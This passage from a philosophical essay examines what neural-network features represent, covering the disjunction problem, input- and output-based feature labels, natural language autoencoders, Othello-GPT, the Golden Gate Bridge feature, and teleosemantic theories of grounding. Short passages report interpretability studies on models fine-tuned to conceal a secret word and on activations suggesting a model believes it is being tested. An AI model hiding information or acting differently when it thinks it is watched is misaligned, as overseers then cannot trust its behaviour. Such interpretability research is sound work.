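A related problem is how far back in a causal chain to look for what a state represents. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image in a camera, the camera records the image as pixels, and the pixels activate the state. The dog, the image and the pixels are all causes of the state, and they nearly always occur together. But if someone photographs a realistic toy dog, the image and the pixels can activate the state without a dog. The state is then wrong if it represents dogs, but right if it represents a pattern of pixels.

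### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at passing flies, but it also snaps at small lead pellets that an experimenter throws past it. Philosophers have variously proposed that the state that causes the snap represents a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. The frog is wrong about the pellet if the state represents a fly or food, but right if it represents a small, dark, moving thing, even though the pellet isn't food.

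Fodor himself answers this by looking at how a state's causes depend on one another. Horses activate the dog state only because they can look like dogs. They would stop activating it if dogs did, but dogs would still activate it if horses stopped, so Fodor concludes that the state represents dogs. Flies trigger the frog only because they are small, dark and moving. If all flies turned white, the frog would ignore them but still snap at pellets, so by the same reasoning its state represents small, dark, moving things.

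But we can repeat the argument, because small, dark, moving things trigger the frog's response only by casting a certain pattern on its retina, and dogs activate a network only through pixels. Fodor could reply that there is no single pattern, since a dog looks different from each side, but a long list of patterns would serve just as well, and the early layers of an image classifier compute something like such a list. His solution therefore handles the horse case better than it explains why a state represents a distant object rather than the patterns that object produces on the retina or in the pixels.

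Other philosophers decide what a state represents by looking at how later processes use it. Snapping benefits a frog only if there is food in front of it, so on this view the state that triggers the snap represents food rather than a pattern on the retina. But a snap also fails if the fly is poisonous or out of reach, and it seems too generous to say the frog's state means "wholesome food within reach of my tongue". Another objection is that the frog's eyes can't distinguish food from lead pellets.

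Harding intends her three criteria to suit both theories that emphasise the process that produces a state and theories that emphasise the process that consumes it. On many of these theories, a state's history also gives it a function, but the choice between cause and use still arises.

### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Interpretability researchers can name a feature by describing the inputs that activate it or the outputs it promotes. Most automated systems have used inputs. In these systems, a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common.

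*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with two that start from outputs. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other amplifies the feature while the model reads random passages, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns each list into a description.

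They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature if the description was right and five that should not. The description passed if the feature was more active on average for the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two other randomly chosen features. A judge model received the description and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

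Across about 12,000 features and neurons in four language models, descriptions based on inputs usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test than descriptions based on outputs. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined the methods generally did best on both tests. One feature activated mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it promoted talk of war. Together, these results suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would have identified alone.

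Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

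The output methods also found inputs that activated some "dead" features, which had never activated on the texts researchers searched. Prompts built from the output descriptions activated 62% of the dead features in one set of autoencoders and 9% in another. A label based on inputs therefore depends on which inputs researchers collected.

The input test is too weak to settle a disjunction problem. A dog feature would pass under the label "dog", "animal" or "dog or badly lit horse", because sentences written from any of these labels activate it more than sentences about, say, taxation do. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not (for "dog", one might mention a wolf), and the label has to be right about at least 80% of each.

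Liu and colleagues used an automated agent that revises its labels after each test to obtain reliable descriptions of both inputs and outputs for 215 features of Gemma 2 2B. The input and output descriptions had the same meaning for only 29% of these features. For 64%, the meanings differed but were connected in an understandable way, and for 7% the evidence established no connection. The table gives some of their examples.

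| The feature activates on | Amplifying it promotes | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | Same meaning |
| tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" | Connected |
| currencies | "Somalia", "Iraqi", "Mexican" | Connected |
| "alone" | "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" | Connected |
| "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" | None established |

These percentages are less precise than they look, because the researchers used a language model to help sort the pairs, and "same meaning" is a matter of judgment. This may partly explain why Gur-Arieh and colleagues found more agreement.

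A state can represent one thing and promote another, so a difference between input and output labels does not show that most features represent two things. Someone who sees dark clouds may reach for an umbrella, but the clouds are a sign of rain, not of umbrellas. Similarly, a language model's job is to predict what comes next, so a state that represents tourism should make the names of resorts more likely. An output label describes a state's effect. On a use-based theory, the state represents what has to be the case for that effect to be appropriate, so the frog's state represents food even though it leads to a snap. For the feature that promotes "war", the use-based content would be something like "a commercial contest that people call a war", which neither a list of inputs nor a list of outputs gives directly.

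A feature's effect can also vary with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a feature's effects are across the contexts that activate it, since some features may have the same effect everywhere while others have scattered effects. A feature with scattered effects has no single output label, so a use-based theorist would have to look for a separate content in each context or for something more abstract that the contexts share.

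### Putting activations into words

A newer method dispenses with lists of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the describer when the reconstruction is close to the original. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

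$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2} ,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Editing the descriptions can change the model's output in the expected way. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout the description. They then reconstructed an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and steered the model with the difference between them. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and the most common new endings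 were "mouse" and "house".

But the descriptions also contain many false details, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. A description of a text about Korean history might name a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust recurring themes more than specific claims.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that the describer does more than guess at the text the model was reading. Researchers fine-tuned copies of four models to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") and used describers trained on the original models. The descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The prompts contained none of these words and were identical for all copies of the same model, so the describers must have used something in the activations.

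In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without being true of it. They imagine describing a state as one that activates on words like "sorry" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half of that description may be enough for the reconstruction. If we replace the second half with the claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, the score changes only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction, regardless of whether the claim is true.

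Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated false ones, which suggests that closeness to the topic explains much of the effect. The experiment also covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing.

The disjunction problem returns when these descriptions suggest that a model believes it is being tested. Such descriptions are more common during tests than in ordinary use, and less common when researchers make the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that represents artificial prompts, or the formatting of benchmarks, would show the same pattern. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, and both were conversations about designing tests. Those two flags are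 errors if the underlying state represents "I am being tested", but not if it represents "testing is relevant here".

Researchers can't always tell when a description is wrong, either. If the describer mentions dogs while the model processes a recipe, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the description "implausible" rather than false, because it might still be true of the computation. That caution is sensible as long as nothing has settled what the activation represents.

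### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Othello-GPT, the small model trained only on lists of moves, is a good test of whether researchers can use experiments to choose between two labels. In 2022 Li, Hopkins and colleagues, who built it, trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. The model seemed to store the board in a nonlinear format.

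In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for pieces belonging to the player about to move and "theirs" for the opponent's. Linear probes on the later layers then classified over 99% of squares correctly.

A little arithmetic explains the difference. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $1$ if the piece belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The colour of the piece, with $1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is

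$$c = m \times t .$$

Suppose a direction stores $m$. It matches the colour perfectly on black's turns and is perfectly reversed on white's. These correlations cancel out over a whole game, so a linear probe can extract almost nothing about colour from it, even if another direction stores $t$. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply $m$ by $t$ to recover the colour. On average a little over half the squares are occupied, so a linear probe that identified empty squares but assigned colours at random would get about a quarter of all squares wrong, close to the error rate of the 2022 linear probes.

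The model therefore carries information about both colour and ownership, but ownership is in a format that is easier to use. Ownership is also the property needed to work out legal moves, because the rule is the same for both players once the pieces are described as "mine" and "theirs". Adding one vector can change a piece from "theirs" to "mine" whichever colour is moving, whereas a vector for "black" would have to work in opposite ways on alternate turns. Cause and use here both support the view that the state represents "mine" rather than "black".

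Other candidate properties remain. Nothing in the model is a player, so "mine" is just shorthand for "belonging to whoever moves next". Turns usually alternate, so this is almost the same as "belonging to whoever made the earlier moves with the same parity (odd or even) as the next one". But in Othello a player with no legal move has to pass, and after a pass the two descriptions pick out different players, so researchers could test which one the direction follows.

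Williams and colleagues mention another family of theories, on which internal states represent something because their structure matches that of the thing represented. Sixty-four related directions resemble an Othello board in structure. But rotating the board 180 degrees changes neither the rules nor the starting position, so structure alone can't determine whether a direction represents one corner or the opposite one. To determine that, we have to look at which move in the input affects the direction.

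Later studies cast doubt on how unified the model's representation of the board is. In 2024, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues argued that the model works out the board with many local rules of thumb, not one general procedure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned models trained on Othello moves to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true ones. These models seem to have grouped positions by their legal moves, so "a position with these legal moves" may be a better label for some of what they learned than "this arrangement of pieces".

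### The Golden Gate Bridge

Anthropic's researchers reported the Golden Gate Bridge feature in 2024, after training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature activated on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although they had trained the autoencoders only on text. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

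The photographs activate the feature without containing the bridge's English name, which is good evidence that the feature doesn't represent the name. They also show that "text about the bridge" is too narrow a description. But "material about the bridge", whether words or pictures, fits all the inputs, because the bridge can affect the model only through such material. This is the problem of distance again, and more inputs of the same kind can't solve it. The steering result doesn't solve it either. When the model calls itself a bridge, the feature is far outside its normal range, so the result is weak evidence about what the feature ordinarily does.

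Experiments are more useful for the disjunction problem. The 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon is also a red suspension bridge and looks a lot like the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose a photograph of it activated the feature. We could call this an error, or we could say that the feature represents red suspension bridges. To help decide, we could ask the model where the photograph was taken. If it answered "San Francisco", but answered "Lisbon" once we suppressed the feature, the later layers would be using the feature as a sign of the Golden Gate Bridge in particular. If it answered "Lisbon" with the feature active, the broader label would be more plausible.

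Another test comes from Chisholm's remaining mark of the intentional, that swapping one description of a thing for another can make a true report false. The Golden Gate Bridge is the suspension bridge that opened at the mouth of San Francisco Bay in 1937. If "the feature represents the bridge" means only that certain inputs activate the feature and certain outputs follow, we can use either description, because the inputs and outputs stay the same. But a person can think about the Golden Gate Bridge without thinking of it as having opened in 1937.

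Researchers could give the model a description of the bridge without its name. They should choose a description from which the model can identify the bridge when asked, since the feature might otherwise stay inactive because the model had failed to identify the bridge. If the model then answered questions about the bridge correctly while the feature stayed inactive, the feature would be tied to one way of picking out the bridge rather than to the bridge however it is described. If every description from which the model could identify the bridge activated the feature, there would be little reason to include a particular description in the feature's content.

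Šekrst and Geld discuss a similar case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found a "Texas" feature that was active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first description helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin. In Gottlob Frege's terms, the two descriptions have the same *reference*, the thing they pick out, but different *senses*, the ways they present that thing.

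The replacement experiment supports a claim about reference, since we would expect "Sacramento" under either description of Texas. It doesn't show that the feature presents Texas as the state where Dallas is. If the same feature is active when the prompt mentions Houston, the feature probably doesn't present Texas that way, and the connection with Dallas is made in the earlier steps. A single direction may well have a reference but no sense. In that case, we can swap descriptions of Texas in a report of what the feature represents without making the report false, although some descriptions will still make a poor explanation.

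### How far experiments can narrow the candidates

The general method is to find inputs that fit one candidate label but not the other. Biologists can do this with pellets, but researchers who study networks can do it more easily because they can write any input, record every activation and repeat a run with one change. To distinguish "verb" from "ends in -s", they need only a verb such as "danced" and a noun such as "rugs".

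The results may still not favour one label. Suppose the state's value is 0.7 if the word is a verb, plus 0.3 if it ends in "-s". In a dataset where all the verbs end in "-s" and nothing else does, the value is always 1 or 0, and the labels "verb" and "word ending in -s" both fit perfectly. On new words, "danced" gives 0.7 and "rugs" gives 0.3. If one later component responds to any value above 0.5 and another to any value above 0.2, they behave identically on the original data, but on new words the first responds only to verbs and the second also responds to other words ending in "-s". On a use-based theory, the state then represents "verb" for the first component and "verb or word ending in -s" for the second.

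Retraining the network on data that separate the two properties wouldn't settle which one the original state represents, because it would produce a different network. How much weight to give inputs unlike anything in the training data is also debatable. The response to "rugs" might show what the state represented all along, or it might be an accident that went uncorrected because it never caused errors in training.

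Other candidate properties always occur together. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so no picture could show whether a state represents triangles with equal sides or triangles with equal angles.

### When nothing settles the content

Harding is willing to call it "genuinely indeterminate" which of two properties the activations represent if the two went together in the training data and no edit can change one without changing the other. To measure how closely they are linked, she suggests making many random changes to an activation and comparing how the predictions of the probes for each property change. She treats representation as a matter of degree and thinks the threshold for calling something a representation should depend on what we want to explain.

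A state's content is indeterminate only when nothing about the network favours one label over another. This differs from having several contents. Harding stresses that one pattern of activations can represent two unrelated properties, and that two correlated properties can have separate vehicles. In those cases an edit could in principle change one property and leave the other alone.

Harding's test can't show by itself that a state's content is indeterminate. Two properties may coincide only in the researcher's data, and a few new words might have one property but not the other. Until someone has tried such words, we don't know what the state represents. It becomes reasonable to call the content indeterminate when the labels differ on some inputs and neither the state's response to those inputs nor the later layers' use of the state favours one label.

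Ordinary vagueness suggests that a state can have content even when that content is indeterminate. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but some people are definitely bald. Similarly, whether the frog's state is wrong about the pellet depends on whether we label its content "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", but if an electrode makes the frog snap at empty air, the state is wrong under all three labels. We can say that the frog made a mistake without choosing a label, and there is no reason to expect a frog's state, or a network's, to match an English word exactly.

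This defence works only if every remaining candidate for what the state represents allows for error. If "whatever activates this state" is still a candidate, no activation is definitely an error, because the state is never wrong under that reading. Listing more causes can't rule out this candidate, since it fits them all. Unless something gives the state a function it can fail to perform, the indeterminacy is a reason to doubt that the state has content at all, not just that its content can be labelled precisely.

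Even if every candidate property allows for error, an explanation can fail when the candidates differ on whether the state made the error in question. BERT's state was wrong about "waltzes" if it represents "verb", but right if it represents "ends in -s", since the word does end in "-s". If it is indeterminate which of these the state represents, it is also indeterminate whether the state was wrong, and nobody can use that mistake to explain the verdict on John's dancing. If the candidates were "verb" and "verb or adverb", the state would be wrong either way, and the explanation would hold even if it stayed indeterminate which one the state represents.

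## Whether features are about text or about the world

BERT's state could be wrong about "waltzes" only if it had a function that it failed to perform. According to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories, a state gets such a function, and thereby its content, from a history of selection, learning or design. Language models raise a problem for these theories that frogs don't, because the models learn mostly from text. A model may therefore have learned to track the text and not the things people write about. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, might be about how people use the bridge's name.

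The explanation of BERT's mistake doesn't depend on whether features are about text or about the world. Being a noun is a property of words, and BERT learned to fill in missing words, which is easier for a network that distinguishes nouns from verbs. Someone who thinks a language model can represent only text could still accept that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. The question does matter for claims that a model represents places, dates, bridges or emotions.

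### How a history could give a state content

Dretske and Millikan both explain error by appealing to functions, but they emphasise different sources for those functions. For Millikan, the basic source is natural selection, as with the beavers' warning splash. Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that beliefs get their content from learning within an animal's lifetime. Suppose a bird eats a poisonous orange butterfly, falls ill, and afterwards leaves orange butterflies alone. A state that indicates orange wings now controls what the bird does, and it does so because of what it indicates. That gives the state the function of indicating orange wings.

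The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a more general account that covers both histories. He says a representation is an internal state that stands in an *exploitable relation* to something in the world, such as a correlation. The system computes with this state, which helps it perform a task. An outcome counts as a task if a *stabilising process* has led the system to produce it reliably. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea lists three such processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and behaviour that helps an individual survive and so keep behaving that way.

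On this account, frogs' habit of snapping at small, dark, moving things lasted only because most of the things they caught were nutritious flies, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed at its task.

### Swampman and the lucky network

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in what their states are about. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. But it has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so on Millikan's theory its states have no functions and are not about anything. Many philosophers think this shows the theory is wrong, since Swampman seems to think about dinner when it opens the fridge.

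Shea accepts that Swampman has no representations at first but holds that it soon acquires some. Once it has found food, eaten and survived, its habit of looking for food has contributed to its persistence. When it burns a hand and then avoids the stove, it has learned from feedback. Shea argues that it makes sense for Swampman to start without representations, because we use them to explain how a system succeeds at its tasks, and Swampman has no tasks at the moment of the lightning strike.

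A similar case is possible for neural networks. Suppose a new network's random initial weights happened to be identical to the weights of the trained Llama-2. Every probe would score the same on both networks, and every intervention would have the same effect. But no training shaped the new network, so on a teleosemantic theory its states would have no content. A copy of Llama-2 is different because its weights result from Llama-2's training.

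On these theories, experiments on a finished network can't establish what its states represent unless researchers also know what training favoured, and why. A critic could object that we would explain the lucky network's wrong answers in the same way as Llama-2's. A teleosemanticist would reply that, so far, only the purposes of whoever is using the network make those answers wrong. If engineers started to fine-tune it, feedback would stabilise some of its outputs, and its states could gradually acquire content, like Swampman's.

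### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a program that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether language models have the same problem with vectors.

In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a superintelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Its replies about coconuts might be sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut, so only the castaway seems to give the replies any meaning.

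Coelho Mollo and Millière think this intuition is mistaken about language models. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something outside language. The information condition requires the state to stand in an appropriate causal and informational relation to that thing. The selection condition requires the state's history to have given it the function of carrying this information.

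Neither condition mentions senses or a body. To show that these are not what matters, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Engineers collect lifelong recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but linking words to images doesn't explain what makes the images about anything. Like a language model, the network would learn only from records of other people's interactions with the world.

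### Does text carry information about the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the information condition through indirect links to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Language models learn from text by people who deal with the world or learned from others who do, so the models are one more link in the chain. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) agrees that these links are much like many of our own but finds the selection condition harder to meet.

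Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, doubts that the information condition is so easy to satisfy. People often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This objection is good if the model's state is supposed to indicate that a coconut is present, but it is weaker for lasting facts. Across thousands of place names, Llama-2's activations vary with the latitude of the place named, and this correlation doesn't depend on writers being in the places they write about. However, static word vectors carry some of the same information, so the condition is not very demanding.

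### What training selects for

The selection condition is harder to meet because a language model's basic training rewards only predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training, in which people rank a model's answers by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Whether an answer is true depends on the world. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings and then adjust the language model to earn higher predicted scores. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model trained this way has the function of producing true statements, and that it misrepresents when it produces false ones.

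Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire a temporary function from its prompt. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 examples that paired colour words with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue, then asked for the codes of other colours. The examples set a standard for the model's answers that depends on what the colours are like. The model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, but they cite evidence that the prompt's effect is equivalent to a form of learning.

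The argument from fine-tuning starts from a function of the whole model, but its conclusion has to be about the functions of particular states. In a post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière fill this gap by saying that states which help to produce true answers persist through fine-tuning *because* they carry the relevant information. That may be true of some states, but it has to be shown for each one. Raters have probably never seen a question about the latitude of a particular village in Mali, so they can't have selected the model's activation for that village. They may have selected a general direction for latitude, if it improved answers about other places. The activation for the village could then be wrong because it is a value on that direction, just as a thermometer can be wrong at a temperature that nobody has tested.

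### Co-occurrence, human beliefs or facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 ICML paper, accepts the teleosemantic framework for the sake of argument but challenges the selection condition. It concludes that the features of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning then shifts representation towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their ratings of outputs.

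A simplified network shows why someone might think so. Suppose that a state with activation $a$ affects the probability $p$ of a certain next word through a single weight $w$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-wa})$. Let $y$ be 1 if the training text continues with that word and 0 if it doesn't. Standard training changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y - p)\,a ,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If $a$ is positive, the link gets stronger whenever the word appears. Only $y$ comes from outside the network, and it is a fact about text. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, $y$ records whether the model itself produced the word, and a reward $R$ scales the change:

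$$\Delta w = \eta\,R\,(y - p)\,a .$$

Now the outside influence is $R$, which depends on what raters approve of.

As with the question about the Great Wall, the most likely answer may not be true. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". Williams counts "Warsaw" as a success for a model trained only on prediction, but as a failure for a model whose fine-tuning favoured true answers.

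A defender of the ICML paper's conclusion could change the example so that the capital moves before the fine-tuning and the raters, who haven't heard, still reward "Warsaw". More generally, suppose that raters have true beliefs about 90 questions out of 100 and approve only of answers they believe. A model that tracks the facts is rewarded on 90 questions and one that tracks the raters' beliefs on all 100, so training favours tracking the beliefs where the two differ.

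Both sides accept that a state's content depends on what training selected it to track. The ICML paper argues that language models lack the kind of selection history that would make their states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that selection through human judgments can favor states that track something other than those judgments.

The fact that the training objective concerns text isn't enough to support the ICML paper's conclusion about pretraining. A part can have a more specific function than the whole. Natural selection favours reproduction, but a heart's function is to pump blood, and the frog's state doesn't represent reproduction. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens because its developers trained it to predict them. Prediction could also involve facts.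 In Williams's example, a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes.

This shows only that a pretrained state *could* have the function of tracking the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière make their case for pretraining more tentatively and mostly for formal domains such as board games, where models like Othello-GPT track the board to predict moves. But Othello is a poor test of whether a state tracks the text or the world, because the moves completely determine the board. Any state that tracks the board also tracks a property of the text. To separate the two, researchers would need facts that can change while the text stays the same, as in the Polish example.

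The case for human beliefs also has a weakness, which is that it seems to apply to schoolchildren too. A child who learns capital cities from a teacher's ticks and crosses would get more ticks by tracking the teacher's beliefs than by tracking the facts. But we don't conclude that the child's thoughts about Poland are about the teacher. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say the same about raters, whose beliefs are mostly true because they respond to the facts.

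The best reply is that the child has seen cities and can already think about places, whereas a text-only model has nothing else to connect it to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, contrasts the model with a frog, which goes hungry if it snaps at shadows, whether or not anyone is judging it. On Cojocariu's view, a language model gets its connection to the world from its raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from animals, but they treat how a state acquired its content as a separate question from whether it has any. A state that got its content through people might keep that content when nobody is there to interpret it.

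The word "derivative" blurs this distinction. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that language models may have a "derivative, language-mediated" form of reference, in which the world shapes human practice, practice shapes text, and text shapes the model's weights. Most people's knowledge of uranium is derivative in this sense too. Derived intentionality, the kind words on a page have, is different because it depends on users. Rhee's causal chain doesn't imply that a model's states depend on users this way.

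The argument about raters would not apply to training that bypasses human judgment, such as rewarding a model when its program runs correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention robots controlled by models that learned from images, language and movements together. They say that some states in these systems persisted because they helped the robot choose actions with the right results. If a state guides a robot's hand to a cup because states of that kind led to successful grasps, there is much less reason to say that it represents human beliefs about cups.

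For text-only models, the ICML paper's conclusion looks more plausible for pretraining than for fine-tuning. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights in response to text, and there is little evidence that any particular state tracks facts separately from text. For fine-tuning, the answer depends on whether selection through people's judgments can give a state a function directed at the world, which teleosemantic theorists have not settled.

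Features would be intentional whether they are about text or about the world. A state that represents co-occurrence statistics is about those statistics and can misrepresent them, for example by treating two words as likely neighbours when they seldom appear together. The ICML paper argues that a system can have some abilities that concern the world, including understanding, without states directed at the world, so it doesn't infer that language models are incompetent.

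### When a network's structure matches the world's

Some researchers base content on structure instead of correlation. Landmarks on a map of London stand in spatial relations that match those of the real landmarks. In general, a *structural correspondence* pairs internal states with things in the world so that relations between the states preserve relations between the things. If $f$ is the pairing, $R$ the relation between states and $S$ the relation between things, then

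$$R(a,b) \text{ holds exactly when } S\big(f(a), f(b)\big) \text{ holds.}$$

The relations among representations don't have to be of the same kind as the relations among the things they represent. Williams describes *place cells* in a rat's brain, each of which is most active in one location. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other, so strength of connection corresponds to nearness. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short route to a goal before the rat moves. Researchers found in 2021 that language models produce similar activations for prompts naming similar colours. These similarities had a modest but statistically significant match to a standard map of how people perceive colour.

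Such matches are too easy to find for matching alone to establish content. We can pair any four activations with a teapot, Napoleon, the Moon and the number 7, and define $S$ to hold between two of these things whenever $R$ holds between their activations. The match is perfect, but it doesn't show that the activations represent these things. Requiring $S$ to be a real relation, such as distance, rules out this trick but not coincidence. Williams imagines that distances between states of a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids.

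A model's features can also match the world only because they match text. People use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a model that mirrors only those patterns of use will also mirror the similarities between the colours.

Williams follows Shea in requiring that the system *exploit* the correspondence. One part of this is causal sensitivity, meaning that later processing has to respond to the relation between the states. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, and their shades happened to match the order of some events, the shades would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

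Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. To answer a question about Poland's capital, a language model added a vector to its activation, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to favour their capitals, such as "Beijing" for China. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. The study suggests that differences between activations can affect the output, but doesn't show that distances in general do.

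The other part of exploitation is *success relevance*, which means that the system does better at its task when the correspondence is closer. Williams proposes an experiment to test whether the correspondence that matters is with the world or with patterns in text. The two can differ. For example, the city that texts mention most often with Australia may well be Sydney, although the capital is Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, separately adjust them to match the patterns in text, and compare the effects. They should measure whether the right next word becomes more probable in a pretrained model, and whether answers become more accurate in a model whose fine-tuning favoured true answers.

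An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) comes close to testing whether features are about the world. They trained probes to read the coordinates of cities from two language models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probes associated with the true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. But these were pretrained models, so on Williams's view Chen and colleagues should have measured the probability of the next word instead of accuracy. They also didn't test the rival correspondence between the activations and text.

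Appealing to structure therefore doesn't avoid the dispute about selection. Williams needs a standard of success to decide which correspondence a model exploits, and he takes that standard from the model's training history, so the argument about raters' beliefs applies to it too.

### The structure of a state and the structure it represents

The philosopher Colin Klein distinguishes the structure a model represents from the structure of the model's internal states. According to Sprevak and Fallon, he holds that language models can represent complex structures, such as causal or grammatical ones, in internal formats that are remarkably simple compared with ours. For example, a written list of parents and children can describe a family tree even though the list has no branches.

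In the abstract of the talk *Transformers and the Format of Thought*, Klein defines a format by the operations and guarantees that a representation supports. For example, the same million names can be listed in alphabetical or random order. Alphabetical order guarantees that each name comes after the previous one in the alphabet, so we can find any name in about 20 steps by repeatedly halving the list. In the random list, we might have to check all million.

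In *What Do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that human language relies on "supralinear" formats, whereas transformers support linear ones at best. The difference resembles that between a tree, in which phrases contain other phrases, and a list, in which items follow one another. This sense of "linear" is unrelated to the linear representation hypothesis. Klein concludes that language models are models of the texts we train them on, not of the human capacity for language.

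That conclusion sounds like the ICML paper's claim about co-occurrence, but Klein is asking a different question, whether scientists can learn about human language from how a language model works. A model could work differently from a person and still have states about bridges, so a simple format isn't evidence against content about the world. Conversely, a probe that recovers a map doesn't show that the network's states have the format of a map, since the geometry may be in the probe.

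Klein's distinction challenges theories that rely only on structural correspondence. If a state can represent only what shares its structure, a simple format limits what a network can represent. Theories that also allow correlation and function avoid this limit, because a single number can indicate whether one phrase contains another even though the number itself contains nothing.

### Three options for a theory of AI representation

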